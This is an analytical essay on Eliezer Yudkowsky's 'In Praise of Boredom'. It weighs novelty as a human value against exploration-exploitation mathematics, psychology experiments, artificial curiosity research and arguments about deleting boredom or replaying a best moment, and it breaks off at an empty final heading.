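# Yudkowsky's "In Praise of Boredom": why not replay the best moment forever?

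## What the post says and what it counts as boring

*In Praise of Boredom* is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He published it on 18 January 2009 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and it is now on LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of that blog. It is part of Fun Theory, his series of posts from 2008 and 2009 on what would make life worth living for people who could live very long and rebuild their own minds. The boredom he praises is a standing preference for a steady supply of new things to learn and do. Most people notice this preference through the unpleasant feeling of being bored, but the feeling is separate from the preference.

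Much of the argument depends on the difference between a terminal value, something a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value, something a person wants only because it helps to get something else. Most people want money instrumentally. Yudkowsky thinks novelty may have started out as an instrumental value too, because a taste for it led our ancestors to explore as well as use what they had already found. But people now want novelty for itself, much as they enjoy sex while using birth control. He contrasts people with the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its utility function, the rule that gives each outcome a score for the AI to maximize, counts only paperclips, so the AI could repeat its best method forever without lowering its score.

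Wireheading means producing pleasure or reward directly, for example with an electrode in the brain, instead of through the activities that normally cause it. Orgasmium is the extreme case, matter arranged to experience simple, intense pleasure and nothing else.

Yudkowsky opens by listing sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities. He calls making such a list a fool's errand, since nobody knows how our moral categories would shift if a single emotion disappeared. He writes that losing any one of the three would mean losing most of the expected value of the future, and that humans might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved just these three. Boredom is the only surprising choice, so it needs an argument.

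The argument is mostly about a hypothetical alien species that doesn't want novelty for its own sake. Every member might play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game anyone has found, over and over, while AIs that feel nothing do the drudgery of looking for a better one. These aliens do explore a little. MinibearRex (2013), a LessWrong user, reposted the essay for discussion as *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom* and quoted a summary from the site's wiki that contrasts the aliens with humans. According to the summary, humans do not want to spend most of their time on the best level so far, only occasionally trying another as a candidate for "best".

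More novelty is not always better. A species with a stricter standard of novelty than ours might look at one day in one human life and never bother with the rest. Humans would find that species needlessly chaotic, because its members would never stay with a game long enough to get good at it. Each side would find the other worth visiting only if their standards roughly matched. Alien art would then be new to us and still good by a criterion we could recognise.

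"In Praise of Boredom" tries to explain what repetition is. It doesn't ask whether people should delete their boredom and settle into one perfect moment. Those two scenarios, which both need an account of repetition, come from other posts by Yudkowsky. He discusses deleting boredom in "Complex Novelty", a Fun Theory post from December 2008, where he recoils from a Greg Egan character who has modified himself to love carving table legs. The single experience replayed forever comes from "Value is Fragile", which he posted on 29 January 2009, eleven days after "In Praise of Boredom".

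### When is it the same thing again?

Yudkowsky starts from a rule in *Complex Novelty* that an activity is novel as long as you gain new insights from it. Once you stop learning from it, it is old and therefore boring.

The Rubik's Cube shows how the rule works. Someone who has never met anything like it learns from the first scrambled cube that a fixed sequence of moves (an "operator" or "macro") can swap a few pieces with few side effects, what parity is, how to search, and that some things are impossible. Yudkowsky learned about impossibility from a childhood cube. He worked on it on and off for months before discovering, with the help of a library book, that someone had taken it apart and reassembled it in an unsolvable position. A second cube can still be difficult enough to be worth doing, but it lacks the shock of the first. A 4×4×4 cube offers less that is new, and he doubts that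 even a four-dimensional one would teach anything as fundamental as parity.

"Learning is fun, but it uses up fun," Yudkowsky writes. Something counts as an insight because it makes later problems easier, and a deep insight makes many of them easier at once. So the problems worth having lie between the trivial and the impossible, and they change as a person's skill grows. Some become too easy to be interesting, while others that had been hopeless come within reach.

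The rule fails as a complete test for boredom, though, because breathing would count as boring. Breathing teaches people nothing, and they repeat the same motions for decades, yet nobody should want to get bored with it and stop. Yudkowsky tells readers who would happily give up breathing that they still wouldn't want to get bored with switching transistors, the equivalent chore for a mind running on a computer.

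He therefore exempts two classes of repetition. The first is things that other, non-boring activities require and that are so low-level, or have so few possible variations, that you couldn't avoid repeating them if you tried. Examples are breathing, cell division and obeying the laws of physics. The second is things that are tied up with a person's identity or values and are so general that keeping them fixed still leaves an immense space of specific possibilities. His main example is thinking. He imagines a physicist who, in the middle of a run of discoveries, gets sick of changing beliefs in response to evidence and decides to believe whatever people post on the message board 4chan. He also thinks nobody should tire of caring about sentient minds rather than paperclips. People should look for novelty in the activities and problems that lie between these two classes.

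Two cases mark the edges of the middle. The first shows that a difference far enough below the middle adds no novelty. Someone plays a single level of Super Mario Brothers forever, with the pixels a slightly different colour on each run. No two runs are exactly alike, but Yudkowsky still calls this "the same damn thing, over and over and over again", and it is hard to disagree.

The second case, which approaches the middle from the more abstract side, is a hypothetical sentient version of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, that can't see its own workings. Every game brings new opponents, positions and traps, and the machine is content. Then it becomes able to watch its program run. It sees the same position evaluator, the same routine for sorting the branches, the top branch extended by one move, and the whole procedure starting over. This raises the question of whether it has been doing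 one thing all along. Yudkowsky admits to a small, unreasonable fear that understanding intelligence would have the same effect on him. Every new situation would become one more occasion for being intelligent, and he would have to choose between eternal boredom and deleting the knowledge from his memory.

He doesn't expect it to happen. He already knows about Bayesian updating, the rule in probability theory for revising beliefs on evidence, and learning has not become boring to him. Commenters made the same point with other examples, such as a musician who can fully analyze a Bach partita and still wants to play it. Yudkowsky adds that a mind able to edit itself could reasonably exempt certain levels of introspection from boredom, just as people don't get bored of breathing.

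If a mind may exempt its own algorithm, it needs a reason not to exempt the Mario level too. That reason has to come from the definition of the high-level class, since one chess algorithm allows an immense number of different games. But a Mario level also allows an astronomical number of different button sequences, so the number of possibilities can't be enough by itself. The differences must be ones a player could learn from. The exemption therefore still depends on the learning rule, without which the boundary between the middle and the top would be arbitrary.

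Yudkowsky says this is a proposal for how boredom should work in the long run. He expects that the boredom people actually feel depends on cruder factors, such as predictability, surprise, how much something grabs attention, and how much effort it seems to take.

### Whose boredom is it?

Hanson asked in the comments whether the essay describes the human concept of boring or only "the Eliezer concept". He wrote that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as the money, status and sex keep coming. When they do want something new, such as a car every year or a promotion every two, they want it as a sign of status and do not expect to learn anything from it. If Hanson is right, the essay is wrong that such people want novelty they can learn from, and wrong that they want it for its own sake.

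One commenter replying to Hanson asks whether these people eat the same food every day, drive to the same places and see the same film each time they go to the cinema. In this commenter's view, their lives look repetitive only because Hanson is looking from so far away. Another commenter grants that many people do not seem to pursue novelty from day to day, but suspects they would find a world as static as a video game unbearable. This commenter suggests that novelty may be a "far" value, one people hold about life in the abstract without acting on it much.

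The point about food and films counts against strict repetition, but it gives less support to the learning rule. A different lunch is a change but hardly an insight. If anything, it is closer to the recoloured pixels than to a first Rubik's Cube. Another comment raises the same problem with strawberries. If you eat them every six months, your interest returns each time, though you have learned nothing in between. The rule does not explain why the interest returns, and much ordinary pleasure works this way.

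One commenter divides players into those who can enjoy the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times and those who must have the new Final Fantasy, part of a series of long, story-driven games. The commenter adds that bowling may bore Yudkowsky without boring the people who bowl. The commenter also argues that people who need ever more complexity will use far more energy on their fun, and asks whether it would be fairer to split the resources equally and let those who are happy with repetition enjoy their half for longer.

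Defenders of the essay answered that people who repeat an activity may still be learning. Devoted players could have a finer eye for detail, friends make every race a new social situation, and footballers who practise kicks are learning even if they wouldn't call it that. One defender rewatches *King Kong* and *Halloween* partly because he notices something new each time. Someone else objected that if "novelty" covers watching the same movie over and over, it may be time to find another word. This objection seems right, because if every pastime people keep enjoying turns out to contain hidden learning, the rule would not exclude anything, not even the aliens replaying their favourite level.

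A commenter called Emile proposed a simpler rule, that people do not get bored with an activity that is only a means to something else. Players press the jump button in Mario thousands of times without minding because jumping gets them to the next platform. Breathing and the mechanics of thought are means too, so one exemption replaces Yudkowsky's two. It also covers driving, which is complex and fairly high-level but doesn't bore a driver whose mind is on the destination. A later commenter added a theory from Lostgarden, a game-design blog, that people tolerate repetition roughly in proportion to the fun they expect it to bring later.

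As psychology this is neater than the three levels, but it has gaps. Many means are boring. The same commenter gives the example of a repetitive job in finance that people keep for the pay. The pay explains why they stay, but not why the work would stop being dull. Caring about sentient minds is also not a means to anything, so Emile's exemption does not cover it (though one could answer that caring is not an activity, so it could not be boring in the first place). More importantly, his account does not cover ends. Each jump serves to finish the level, but one still needs something like the learning rule to decide whether finishing the same level for the ten-thousandth time is boring. Emile offers a plausible replacement for the exemptions but leaves the core of the post's account unchanged.

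### What people choose when nobody tells them to learn

Psychologists have since tested whether learning influences what people choose to do. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, analysed the choices of 382 people recruited online for a flat one dollar. Each person saw four families of cartoon monsters, guessed which of two foods a given monster liked, and found out at once whether the guess was right. People played 15 compulsory rounds with each family, then 250 rounds in which they picked whichever family they wanted. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test at the end, and let the other 186 choose as they pleased.

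| Monster family | What determined the food | Share of choices, told to learn | Share of choices, free to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | The only feature that varied | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Second | One of two varying features | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Hardest learnable | Two features in combination | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | Nothing | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The 186 people who were left to choose for themselves spent a third of their time on the easiest family, more than on any other. That looks like a small-scale example of Hanson's observation. But 52 of them mastered all three learnable families, though nobody had asked them to.

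To find out what drove the choices, Ten and colleagues fitted a model in which the appeal of a family is

$$U = w_{PC} \times PC + w_{LP} \times LP$$

Here PC is the share of correct guesses over the last 15 rounds with that family, and LP, for learning progress, is the change in that share between the earlier and later part of the same stretch. The two weights measure how strongly each quantity influences a given person's choices. Among the free choosers, the model with both terms beat its rivals for 74 per cent of people, so recent progress helped to predict what they picked. The average weight on LP was close to zero (0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.64), which suggests that progress attracted some people and put others off, so the model's success doesn't show that most people sought progress. The average weight on PC was 0.26, meaning that people tended to choose what they were already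 getting right.

The random family, a counterpart to the recoloured Mario level, is always unpredictable and has nothing in it to learn. Yudkowsky defines the novel as something with a learnable element not yet covered, so by his definition the family offers no novelty. People whose choices followed learning progress spent less time on it than people who chose whatever they made the most mistakes on. But the group told to learn spent more than a third of its rounds on it, presumably looking for a pattern that wasn't there.

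Surface changes also have some appeal. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and Mars let people move freely between environments containing noisy but learnable sequences. People were more likely to stay where they were making more progress. When choosing where to go next, they responded to both the progress they expected and how new the place looked. New colours may well draw players back to an old level, even if they give players no reason to stay.

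Brändle, Wu and Schulz (2025), in *Leveling up fun*, studied real video games, including 115,032 player-made levels of Super Mario Maker. They measured difficulty by the share of players who failed to finish a level, and enjoyment by the share who gave it a star. Players enjoyed levels of middling difficulty, as a learning account predicts, but they also enjoyed very easy ones. In a separate experiment, 44 people uncovered hidden numbers on a grid and stayed longer on grids with higher numbers, although the points earned them nothing and were not added up into a score. People seem to enjoy success apart from anything they learn from it. Brändle and colleagues also grant that people sometimes enjoy repeatedly solving a Rubik's Cube when they already know how.

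All of these studies describe behaviour, mostly in short sessions of play. Yudkowsky's claim is about what is worth wanting over a very long life, and he had already conceded that boredom as people now feel it follows cruder signals. Neither players' fondness for easy monsters nor a universal appetite for progress, had the studies found one, would therefore settle whether he is right. But he calls the steady trickle of novelty a human terminal value. If people's choices can't settle whether it is one, he needs to give Hanson another way to tell a human value from a personal taste.

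## Would any rational agent avoid repetition anyway?

Yudkowsky calls novelty a human value mostly because of how it evolved. He had explained how such values arise in *Thou Art Godshatter* in 2007. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but no early animal could work out that eating fat in autumn would help it survive the winter and breed in spring. Selection instead produced brains that reward immediate experiences, such as a sweet taste, that had usually led to offspring in the past. When humans became able to plan, they planned for the same rewards, whether or not children followed. Yudkowsky calls this collection of leftover desires "godshatter", and he counts learning for the love of learning among them.

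This partly answers Hanson, since it explains how a whole species could have come to want novelty for its own sake, but it doesn't show that everyone wants it equally. Yudkowsky accepts in *In Praise of Boredom* that every agent has to choose between exploring, which means trying new options to learn their worth, and exploiting the best option found so far. But he denies that an agent needs to get bored to choose well. He therefore warns readers against dismissing worries about a future without boredom on the grounds that boredom evolved because exploring is useful, and that exploring should be useful to any agent with goals.

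Yudkowsky's example is the paperclip maximizer. It divides its resources between looking for better ways to harvest material from stars and make paperclips, and doing the harvesting and production. Early on, the search gets a large share because an improvement found then applies to everything the machine makes later. As the improvements get smaller, the machine puts less into searching and more into making paperclips, until it does almost nothing except repeat one method.

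### How long a search should last

A small calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows how lopsided the split can be. An agent has N turns and an unlimited supply of options. Each option pays a fixed amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and the agent learns the amount by trying the option once. Suppose it tries k options and then repeats the best. The trials pay 1/2 each on average, and the best of k options pays k/(k+1) on average, so the expected total is

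$$\frac{k}{2} + (N-k)\,\frac{k}{k+1}$$

This is highest at k = √(2(N+1)) − 1. With 10,000 turns, the agent should try about 140 options, or 1.4 per cent of its turns, and then repeat the best one 9,860 times, for a total near 9,860. With a million turns, it should try about 1,413, or 0.14 per cent. An agent with a longer future should therefore try more options in total but spend a smaller share of its turns doing so.

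The blog post *feynman restaurant problem* (2022) derives the same formula for a visitor choosing where to eat in a city. The formula depends only on the length of the stay, provided the city has enough restaurants. In a city with ten restaurants, trying them all would make sense only if the visitor stayed at least about 60 days.

The timing of novelty also matters. In *Feynman's restaurant problem*, Gottlieb considers a diner who learns only whether each new dish is the best so far. He points out that, for any given number of new dishes, the diner does at least as well by eating all of them first, because a good dish found early can be ordered again at every later meal. The "steady trickle" of novelty that Yudkowsky thinks people want would therefore be a poor schedule for an agent that cared only about the total.

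An agent that can see exact payoffs can do better than fixing k in advance. It should keep trying new options until one has a payoff above √n/(√n + 1), where n is the number of turns left, and then stay with it. Christian, Russek and Griffiths (2026), in *Resolving Feynman’s restaurant problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies*, deciphered this solution from the physicist Richard Feynman's notes from the 1970s and proved it optimal.

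The reasoning behind the threshold is a calculation of the value of information, meaning how much the agent can expect to gain from knowing something before it decides. Say the best option so far pays b. Trying a new one costs b − 1/2 on average this turn. The new option has a chance of 1 − b of being better, by (1 − b)/2 on average, and the agent would collect the difference on each of the n − 1 turns that follow. So another trial is worth making as long as

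$$\frac{(n-1)(1-b)^2}{2} > b - \frac{1}{2}$$

With 10,000 turns left and a best option that yields 0.9, a trial loses 0.4 on average and brings an expected gain of about 50. If the best option already yields 0.995, the expected gain is only about 0.12 and the average loss is 0.495, so the agent should stop exploring. An agent following this rule makes about 100 trials and ends with a total near 9,900. The threshold for stopping falls as the turns run out, so an agent that has stopped exploring never has a reason to start again.

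Yudkowsky wonders in passing whether people tolerate repetition better as they age because they have less time left to use what they discover. Christian and colleagues found a similar pattern over a much shorter span when they gave 2,520 people 7, 14 or 28 imaginary nights in a city, with a bonus proportional to the total quality of their meals. People became less demanding as the share of nights remaining shrank, and their scores came close to the optimum. Evidently, people do some of their exploring for instrumental reasons. They also explored more in the first few nights than expected from a model in which standards fall steadily. This might reflect a taste for novelty, but Christian and colleagues suggest that people doing the task for the first time may have been reluctant to commit.

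If an option's payoff instead halves each time the agent repeats it, no repeat can yield more than 0.5, which is the average payoff of a new option. The agent therefore never gains by repeating anything, so it tries something new on all 10,000 turns and expects a total of about 5,000. The only change is a penalty for repetition in the agent's utility function. The options and the agent's intelligence are the same as before.

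The second agent gives up almost half of what it could have had, as measured by the first agent's score, so a taste for novelty this strong is a bad way to get anything else. It is also stronger than ours, like that of the species in Yudkowsky's essay that humans would find chaotic. A gentler penalty would let the agent enjoy a good option for a while before moving on. But the second agent is not making a mistake, because each agent gets the most it can by its own standard.

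Yudkowsky restated the argument in 2025 with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the chapter *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, they argue that an AI could estimate the value of information instead of relying on curiosity. They address the objection that some discoveries come from looking into things for no reason, as when someone pokes at an odd patch of soil and finds treasure. They answer that people already have instincts about which things are worth investigating, because investigating them benefited their ancestors. An AI could notice the same pattern in the historical record and adopt a policy of checking odd patches whenever doing so takes little effort. It could also correct that policy faster than evolution corrects human curiosity, which, they note, often draws people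 more to stories about Thor than to the mathematics of lightning.

In their example about boredom, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and can't calculate the best recipe in advance. Given a billion galaxies, it might spend its first million years using up one of them on every plausible kind of cheesecake, never making the same one twice. Once further improvements had become negligible, it would turn the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time. It would know that a human would find this boring, and it wouldn't care. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a real AI to want anything so simple. They specify that a recipe stays just as tasty once the AI has learned it, and the argument depends heavily on that condition.

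### Does every efficient searcher get bored?

Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on LessWrong, argues that a rational agent would avoid repetition anyway. An agent searching a large space of possibilities wastes effort if it keeps sampling the same region, so an efficient one tends to move on. Tyler calls this tendency boredom, and he sees human boredom as a rough version of it, shaped by limited brains. In his view, the paperclip maximizer seems content with repetition only because Yudkowsky imagines it at the end of its search, with nothing left to find. Tyler thinks designers would not need to build boredom into a machine, because almost any goal would produce it, along with a desire for energy and space.

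Much of this fits the calculation above, where the agent never goes back to a bad option. But in Tyler's own example, a gold-mining agent would get bored with unprofitable research but not with digging holes. His kind of boredom would therefore do little to prevent what Yudkowsky worries about, a universe full of profitable holes dug in the same way forever. In an interview, Yudkowsky responded to an objection much like Tyler's. He agreed that ideal agents would converge on one way of balancing exploration and exploitation, but said it leads to a future we would find boring and worthless. Tyler complained that this was mostly assertion. The calculation supports the part about repetition, at least where the best option stays the same, but whether such a future would be worthless is a question about values.

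Soares's 2023 post *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* distinguishes three meanings of "curiosity": something people enjoy and value for itself, a drive that evolved, and a set of behaviours that help an agent understand the world. An AI that gets things done will need the behaviours, such as noticing when it is surprised and looking for an explanation, but it may not value them for their own sake. Tyler shows that efficient agents need the behaviours, but his conclusion requires that they also value them in this way.

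He has a better point about whether the search ever ends. Another critic of "Value is Fragile" suggested that filling the universe with paperclips might involve undecidable problems, which no general procedure can solve, so even a paperclip maximizer would have an endless supply of interesting mathematics. A respondent answered that an agent doesn't have to solve a whole class of problems to get its work done, and can often avoid the hard cases. The respondent also looked at games in which computers have found perfect play. Databases of chess endgames contain winning moves that make no sense to human players and show none of the tactics people admire. The variety of strategies tends to shrink as players approach perfection. Working out the fastest possible run through a video game can be fascinating the first time, but every perfect run after that is the same.

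These are closed games with fixed rules, and the physical world could hold more surprises than chess. But even if the surprises never ran out, an efficient agent would keep exploring only if they kept improving its best method enough to justify the effort of finding them. Neither Yudkowsky nor anyone else in the exchange has shown whether they would.

### Rivals and a changing world

A rational agent might also keep exploring because the best option may not stay best. A commenter on "Value is Fragile" argued that Yudkowsky had considered only an AI with no competitors. Parrots, dogs, cats and humans seem to suffer from boredom, the commenter said, while spiders, sea urchins and most fish apparently do not. The animals that don't mind monotony mostly have small brains, short lives, many offspring and a narrow habitat, so their species can adapt by selection and individuals need to learn little.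 The commenter concluded that in a world of intelligent rivals who keep changing the environment, only minds that keep learning will stay powerful, that those minds will get bored, and that the way to a good future is therefore to keep the competition going.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted in April 2026, makes a more general version of this argument. It argues that a system that fills space with copies of one thing has stopped improving, and better systems will overrun it. Keeping a goal like "paperclips" is also a disadvantage, because the agent has to keep translating its growing knowledge of physics back into a crude human category. Systems that want intelligence and more options for their own sake would have an advantage. The author doesn't expect the winning systems to be kind to humans, and grants that an agent can act curious without having curiosity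 as a terminal value.

That concession leaves the argument incomplete. Competition rewards an agent for learning, and a rival that learns just as much in order to make paperclips behaves the same way. The supposed advantage of wanting knowledge for itself has to come from avoiding the overhead of translating the goal, and the essay gives no estimate of that overhead. Animals are weak evidence about what a planner would need, because evolution built their brains out of drives when it could not produce planning first. It isn't even clear that competition favours intelligence. One reader of the essay pointed to ants, which do very well with little of it, and suggested that swarms of simple, fast-copying agents might beat clever ones.

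Competition may also end. If one AI wins early and permanently, no competitor is left to punish it for repeating itself. The 2026 essay calls this the real crux and replies that even a sole ruler would have to repair itself, police its descendants and watch for threats. Those tasks give it a reason to stay alert, but it could do them all and still fill the rest of its territory with paperclips. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a discussion under "Value is Fragile", one commenter roughly estimates that an evolved alien species has a medium chance of sharing the human wish for a steady trickle of novelty, and a paperclip maximizer a low one. The commenter gives no calculation, but the ordering makes sense if the value is mainly a by-product of evolution.

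An agent in a changing world does have to keep learning, and a standard mathematical model of this is the restless bandit problem. In an ordinary bandit problem, named after the slot machine, an agent chooses repeatedly among options whose payoffs it has to discover. In a restless one, the payoffs also change over time, even for options the agent isn't using. What it learned about an option goes out of date, so trying that option again can be worthwhile.

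Suppose the first agent, whose utility function has no penalty for repetition, has no final turn in sight, and each option has a 1 in 100 chance each turn of switching to a new random payoff. A good option now lasts 100 turns on average, so the agent is always in the position of someone with about 100 turns left, and Feynman's formula still gives the right threshold with n fixed at 100. The agent should accept anything that pays more than 10/11, or about 0.91, and search again when that payoff changes. It never stops trying new options, which take up about one turn in eleven in the long run.

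This agent stays with each good option for as long as the payoff lasts, and it would settle on one for good if the payoffs stopped changing, though an observer might well think it gets bored. How much it explores depends on how fast the payoffs change. If every payoff changed every turn, knowledge would be useless and the agent would have no reason to explore rather than stay put. A long reply to Soares's post makes the same point about learning systems in general, that curiosity is useful only where the world is unpredictable enough to need investigating and stable enough for the results to last.

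Restless problems therefore show that an efficient agent need not end in pure repetition, which is more than the cheesecake example would suggest. But they don't give the agent a reason to value novelty for its own sake. It explores to recover what it has lost, and it would be just as satisfied if it had lost nothing. It would even have some reason to make its surroundings more stable, if it could do so easily.

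### Building curiosity in

Engineers do sometimes give machines a direct reward for novelty. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, the reward for the actual task may be so rare that random attempts never reach it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber began working on artificial curiosity around 1990, and his best-known proposal is a reward for compression progress. The agent keeps a record of what it has observed and looks for regularities that let it store the record in fewer bits. Its reward for learning something is

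$$r = L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}$$

where L is the number of bits it needs to store the same record before and after learning. A familiar pattern earns nothing because the agent has already found the regularity. Random noise earns nothing because there is no regularity to find. This is very close to Yudkowsky's learning rule, and an agent with this reward would soon leave the recoloured Mario level. Schmidhuber's proposal shows that a designer can make learning an end for a machine. It does not show that a machine without such a reward would have to acquire one.

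A cruder version rewards an agent for prediction error, so the less it foresaw what happened, the larger the reward. Anything random then becomes an endless source of reward. Burda and colleagues tested this in 2018 by putting a television in a virtual maze and letting the agent change the channel at random. The agent took much longer to learn its way to the goal. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, and the people in Ten and colleagues' experiment who kept choosing the random monsters had something like it. An agent built to seek the unpredictable can get stuck in front of a screen, which is close to the outcome that boredom is supposed to prevent. So if exploration has to be built in, it matters how novelty is defined.

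Recent work on language models suggests that exploration often doesn't have to be rewarded for its own sake. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), listed in the essayist Gwern's *'RL exploration' directory*, Jiang and colleagues trained language-model agents over several successive attempts at the same task. They rewarded agents for solving the task, with no bonus for novelty, but gave each attempt credit for later successes as well as its own. An agent could then benefit from using an early attempt to gather information. Agents trained this way explored more and did better at puzzles such as Minesweeper than agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Because the training was designed to make early information useful later, the result doesn't mean that exploration appears under any training at all.

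One commenter on Soares's post still expects powerful AIs to have curiosity drives by default. The commenter argues that a superintelligence could plan its way to curious behaviour, but an AI has to become superintelligent first, and rewarding curiosity is a very effective way to get there. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that this could happen, since language models may end up with some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values, as humans did. But they think an AI with a curiosity drive might well replace it with something more efficient once it could.

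Human behavior gives some reason to doubt that last prediction. People who learn why evolution made them curious usually don't want to lose their curiosity, and an AI that had come to value discovery for its own sake would have the same reason to keep it. The case against universal boredom is therefore stronger as a claim about what rationality requires than as a forecast of what training will produce. But whatever was useful in training would shape any drive left over from it, and there is no particular reason to expect that drive to match the mid-level novelty that Yudkowsky thinks people want.

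## Why not delete boredom and replay the best moment?

If rationality doesn't require a taste for novelty, people who can rewrite their own minds are free to remove that taste. Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, has done something close to that. He is a human mind running on a computer, and a program called an exoself gives him a new passion at random intervals. His current passion is carving table legs. He has made 162,329 and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000.

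In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky complains that carving table legs, as Peer does, is unworthy of a human-level intelligence. If Peer is willing to edit himself to enjoy it, he might as well edit himself to enjoy tic-tac-toe, or become a limbless blob having orgasms on a pillow. Yudkowsky also objects that the latest leg teaches Peer nothing he hadn't learned from the 162,328 before it, and that a mind that changes so little hardly lives through time at all.

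It is unclear whether Peer's life lacks novelty. Before the table legs, he did original work in group theory, wrote over 300 comic operas and studied the brain for 67 years, and his next change of vocation is overdue. Yudkowsky thinks Peer has run out of better things to do. One commenter thought the exoself had picked table legs at random after several harder pursuits. If so, Peer's life has plenty of novelty in the long run. It is still disturbing that his fascination with a thing no longer depends on whether it is interesting.

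Other commenters defended the carving. One imagined that Peer has a theory of table legs, which works until the 89,402nd piece of wood has something crawling in it. That defence relies on Yudkowsky's rule, since it justifies the carving by what Peer can learn from it. Another asked whether Yudkowsky wouldn't carve even the four legs needed for a table, and wanted more respect for the pleasure of doing things with no educational value.

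### The case for deletion

Someone who thinks of boredom as a nuisance could argue like this:

1. Repetition is bad because it bores people.
2. People could remove their capacity to be bored.
3. Once they had done so, nothing bad about repetition would remain.

The conclusion follows if step 1 means that boredom is the only thing wrong with repetition. Step 2 is a guess about technology, and Fun Theory already assumes minds that can edit themselves. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject step 1 and hold that repetition can be bad even for someone who doesn't mind it.

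The argument confuses the feeling of boredom with the preference for novelty, which makes it sound more reasonable than it is. A person could delete the unpleasant feeling and still seek out new things, much as a parent could look after a child without being tormented by worry. Yudkowsky has no reason to object to that change, but he does object to losing the preference.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a related distinction between feeling bored and being boring. He imagines a "solved world" in which nothing requires human effort and human nature is fully malleable. People there could easily abolish the feeling of boredom, but a life might still be boring even if the person living it was fascinated. Bayesian Investor's review, also titled *Deep Utopia* (2024), notes that Bostrom spends many pages on whether very long lives and enormous populations would use up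 the opportunities to be interesting.

### Forgetting instead of editing

We can test step 1 without changing anyone's values. Suppose that before each replay of your best moment, a machine wipes your memory of the earlier ones. You still want novelty, and as far as you can tell you are getting it, so you never feel bored. If something is still wrong with this life, it can't be the feeling of boredom.

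The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discussed this case in *Goldfish-Pool Immortality* (2014), a post on his blog, The Splintered Mind. He points out that an immortal human would forget almost everything, because eighty billion neurons can store only a limited amount. He then asks whether a large pool, with a wide range of experiences before the forgetting, would be better than a small one, with a single peak experience repeated forever. He admits that he no longer has a clear sense of what could settle the question, though he tells a commenter that the small pool's lack of growth might be a reason to prefer the larger one.

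The memory wipe is also a problem for Yudkowsky's learning rule. If a person solves her first Rubik's Cube, forgets the solution and solves it again, she gains a real insight both times, so by the rule neither occasion is boring. To object, Yudkowsky would have to apply the rule to her whole life, in which the second solution adds nothing new. His complaint that Peer hardly lives through time suggests that he would, because it is about how much a mind changes over the years.

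Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, considers four views of what an exact repetition is worth. It might add as much value as the original, less, or none, or it might reduce the total by making the original less special. He argues that repetition adds something, using the example of a goldfish that swims round a ring-shaped pool every two minutes and forgets each lap. If you stopped the fish and explained its situation, it would still want to see what was around the next bend. Stopping it would deprive it of something good, however many laps it had done.

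But stopping the fish means ending its experiences, while the usual alternative to a replay is a different good experience. Suppose your best moment is worth 10 the first time, and you could have any number of other moments worth 6 each. If a repeat keeps 70 per cent of the original value, it is worth 7, and you should replay the best moment forever. If it keeps half, it is worth 5, and you should always do something new. The goldfish gives us a reason to think the percentage is above zero, but no way to tell whether it is above 60.

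In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016), the philosopher Ben Bramble argues that a purely repeated pleasure, one that brings nothing qualitatively new into a person's life, does nothing to make that life go better. Bramble is a hedonist about well-being, which means he thinks only pleasure and pain determine how well a life goes. So a person can reject replaying the best moment forever without believing that some activities are worthier than others.

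Bramble's view has awkward consequences, though. A reader of The Splintered Mind's *Duplicating the Universe* (2015) was inclined to think that an exact duplicate adds nothing and an approximate one adds its full value, but couldn't explain why a tiny difference should matter so much. The view is harder to defend if it also applies to pain, because then torturing someone in exactly the same way every day and wiping their memory each night would be no worse for them than doing it once. Hardly anyone would accept that, so a defender needs to explain why pleasure is different.

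### Which self gets to decide?

Yudkowsky's best defence of keeping boredom is that people have to judge a change to their values by the values they have now. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, the 2025 supplement, he and Soares imagine an alien offering you a pill that would make you obsessed with making tiny titanium cubes. After taking it, you would beg not to be changed back, because that would mean fewer cubes, but this gives you no reason to take the pill now. They use the example to explain why an AI that wanted only cubes would turn down an offer of happiness, but the same reasoning applies to a person offered the chance to delete boredom. She can refuse even if she predicts that her edited self would love the replay.

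This is a good answer to the objection that the edited self would endorse the edit. If later approval were enough, any thorough enough edit would be justified, including the cube pill.

But the defence works equally well for any existing preference. The AI turns down happiness for the same reason that the human turns down cubes. A bigot who judged everything by his hatred could turn down a cure for it on the same grounds. The defence explains why someone who values novelty would want to keep valuing it, but it doesn't show that novelty is worth valuing.

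People also want to lose some of their desires. A smoker may want to be rid of his craving because he cares more about his health. *Utopic Nightmares*, a LessWrong post in favour of editing out boredom, points out that people already avoid company that makes them angry, and it groups boredom with hate and anger. Whether boredom belongs with them depends on what else a person cares about. Someone who wants novelty only because monotony is unpleasant has a good reason to take the pill. Hanson's contented winners, who don't seem to want to learn anything new, could take it without contradicting themselves. The defence of boredom works for people who would still want novelty even if monotony were no longer unpleasant.

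### What hedonists can say

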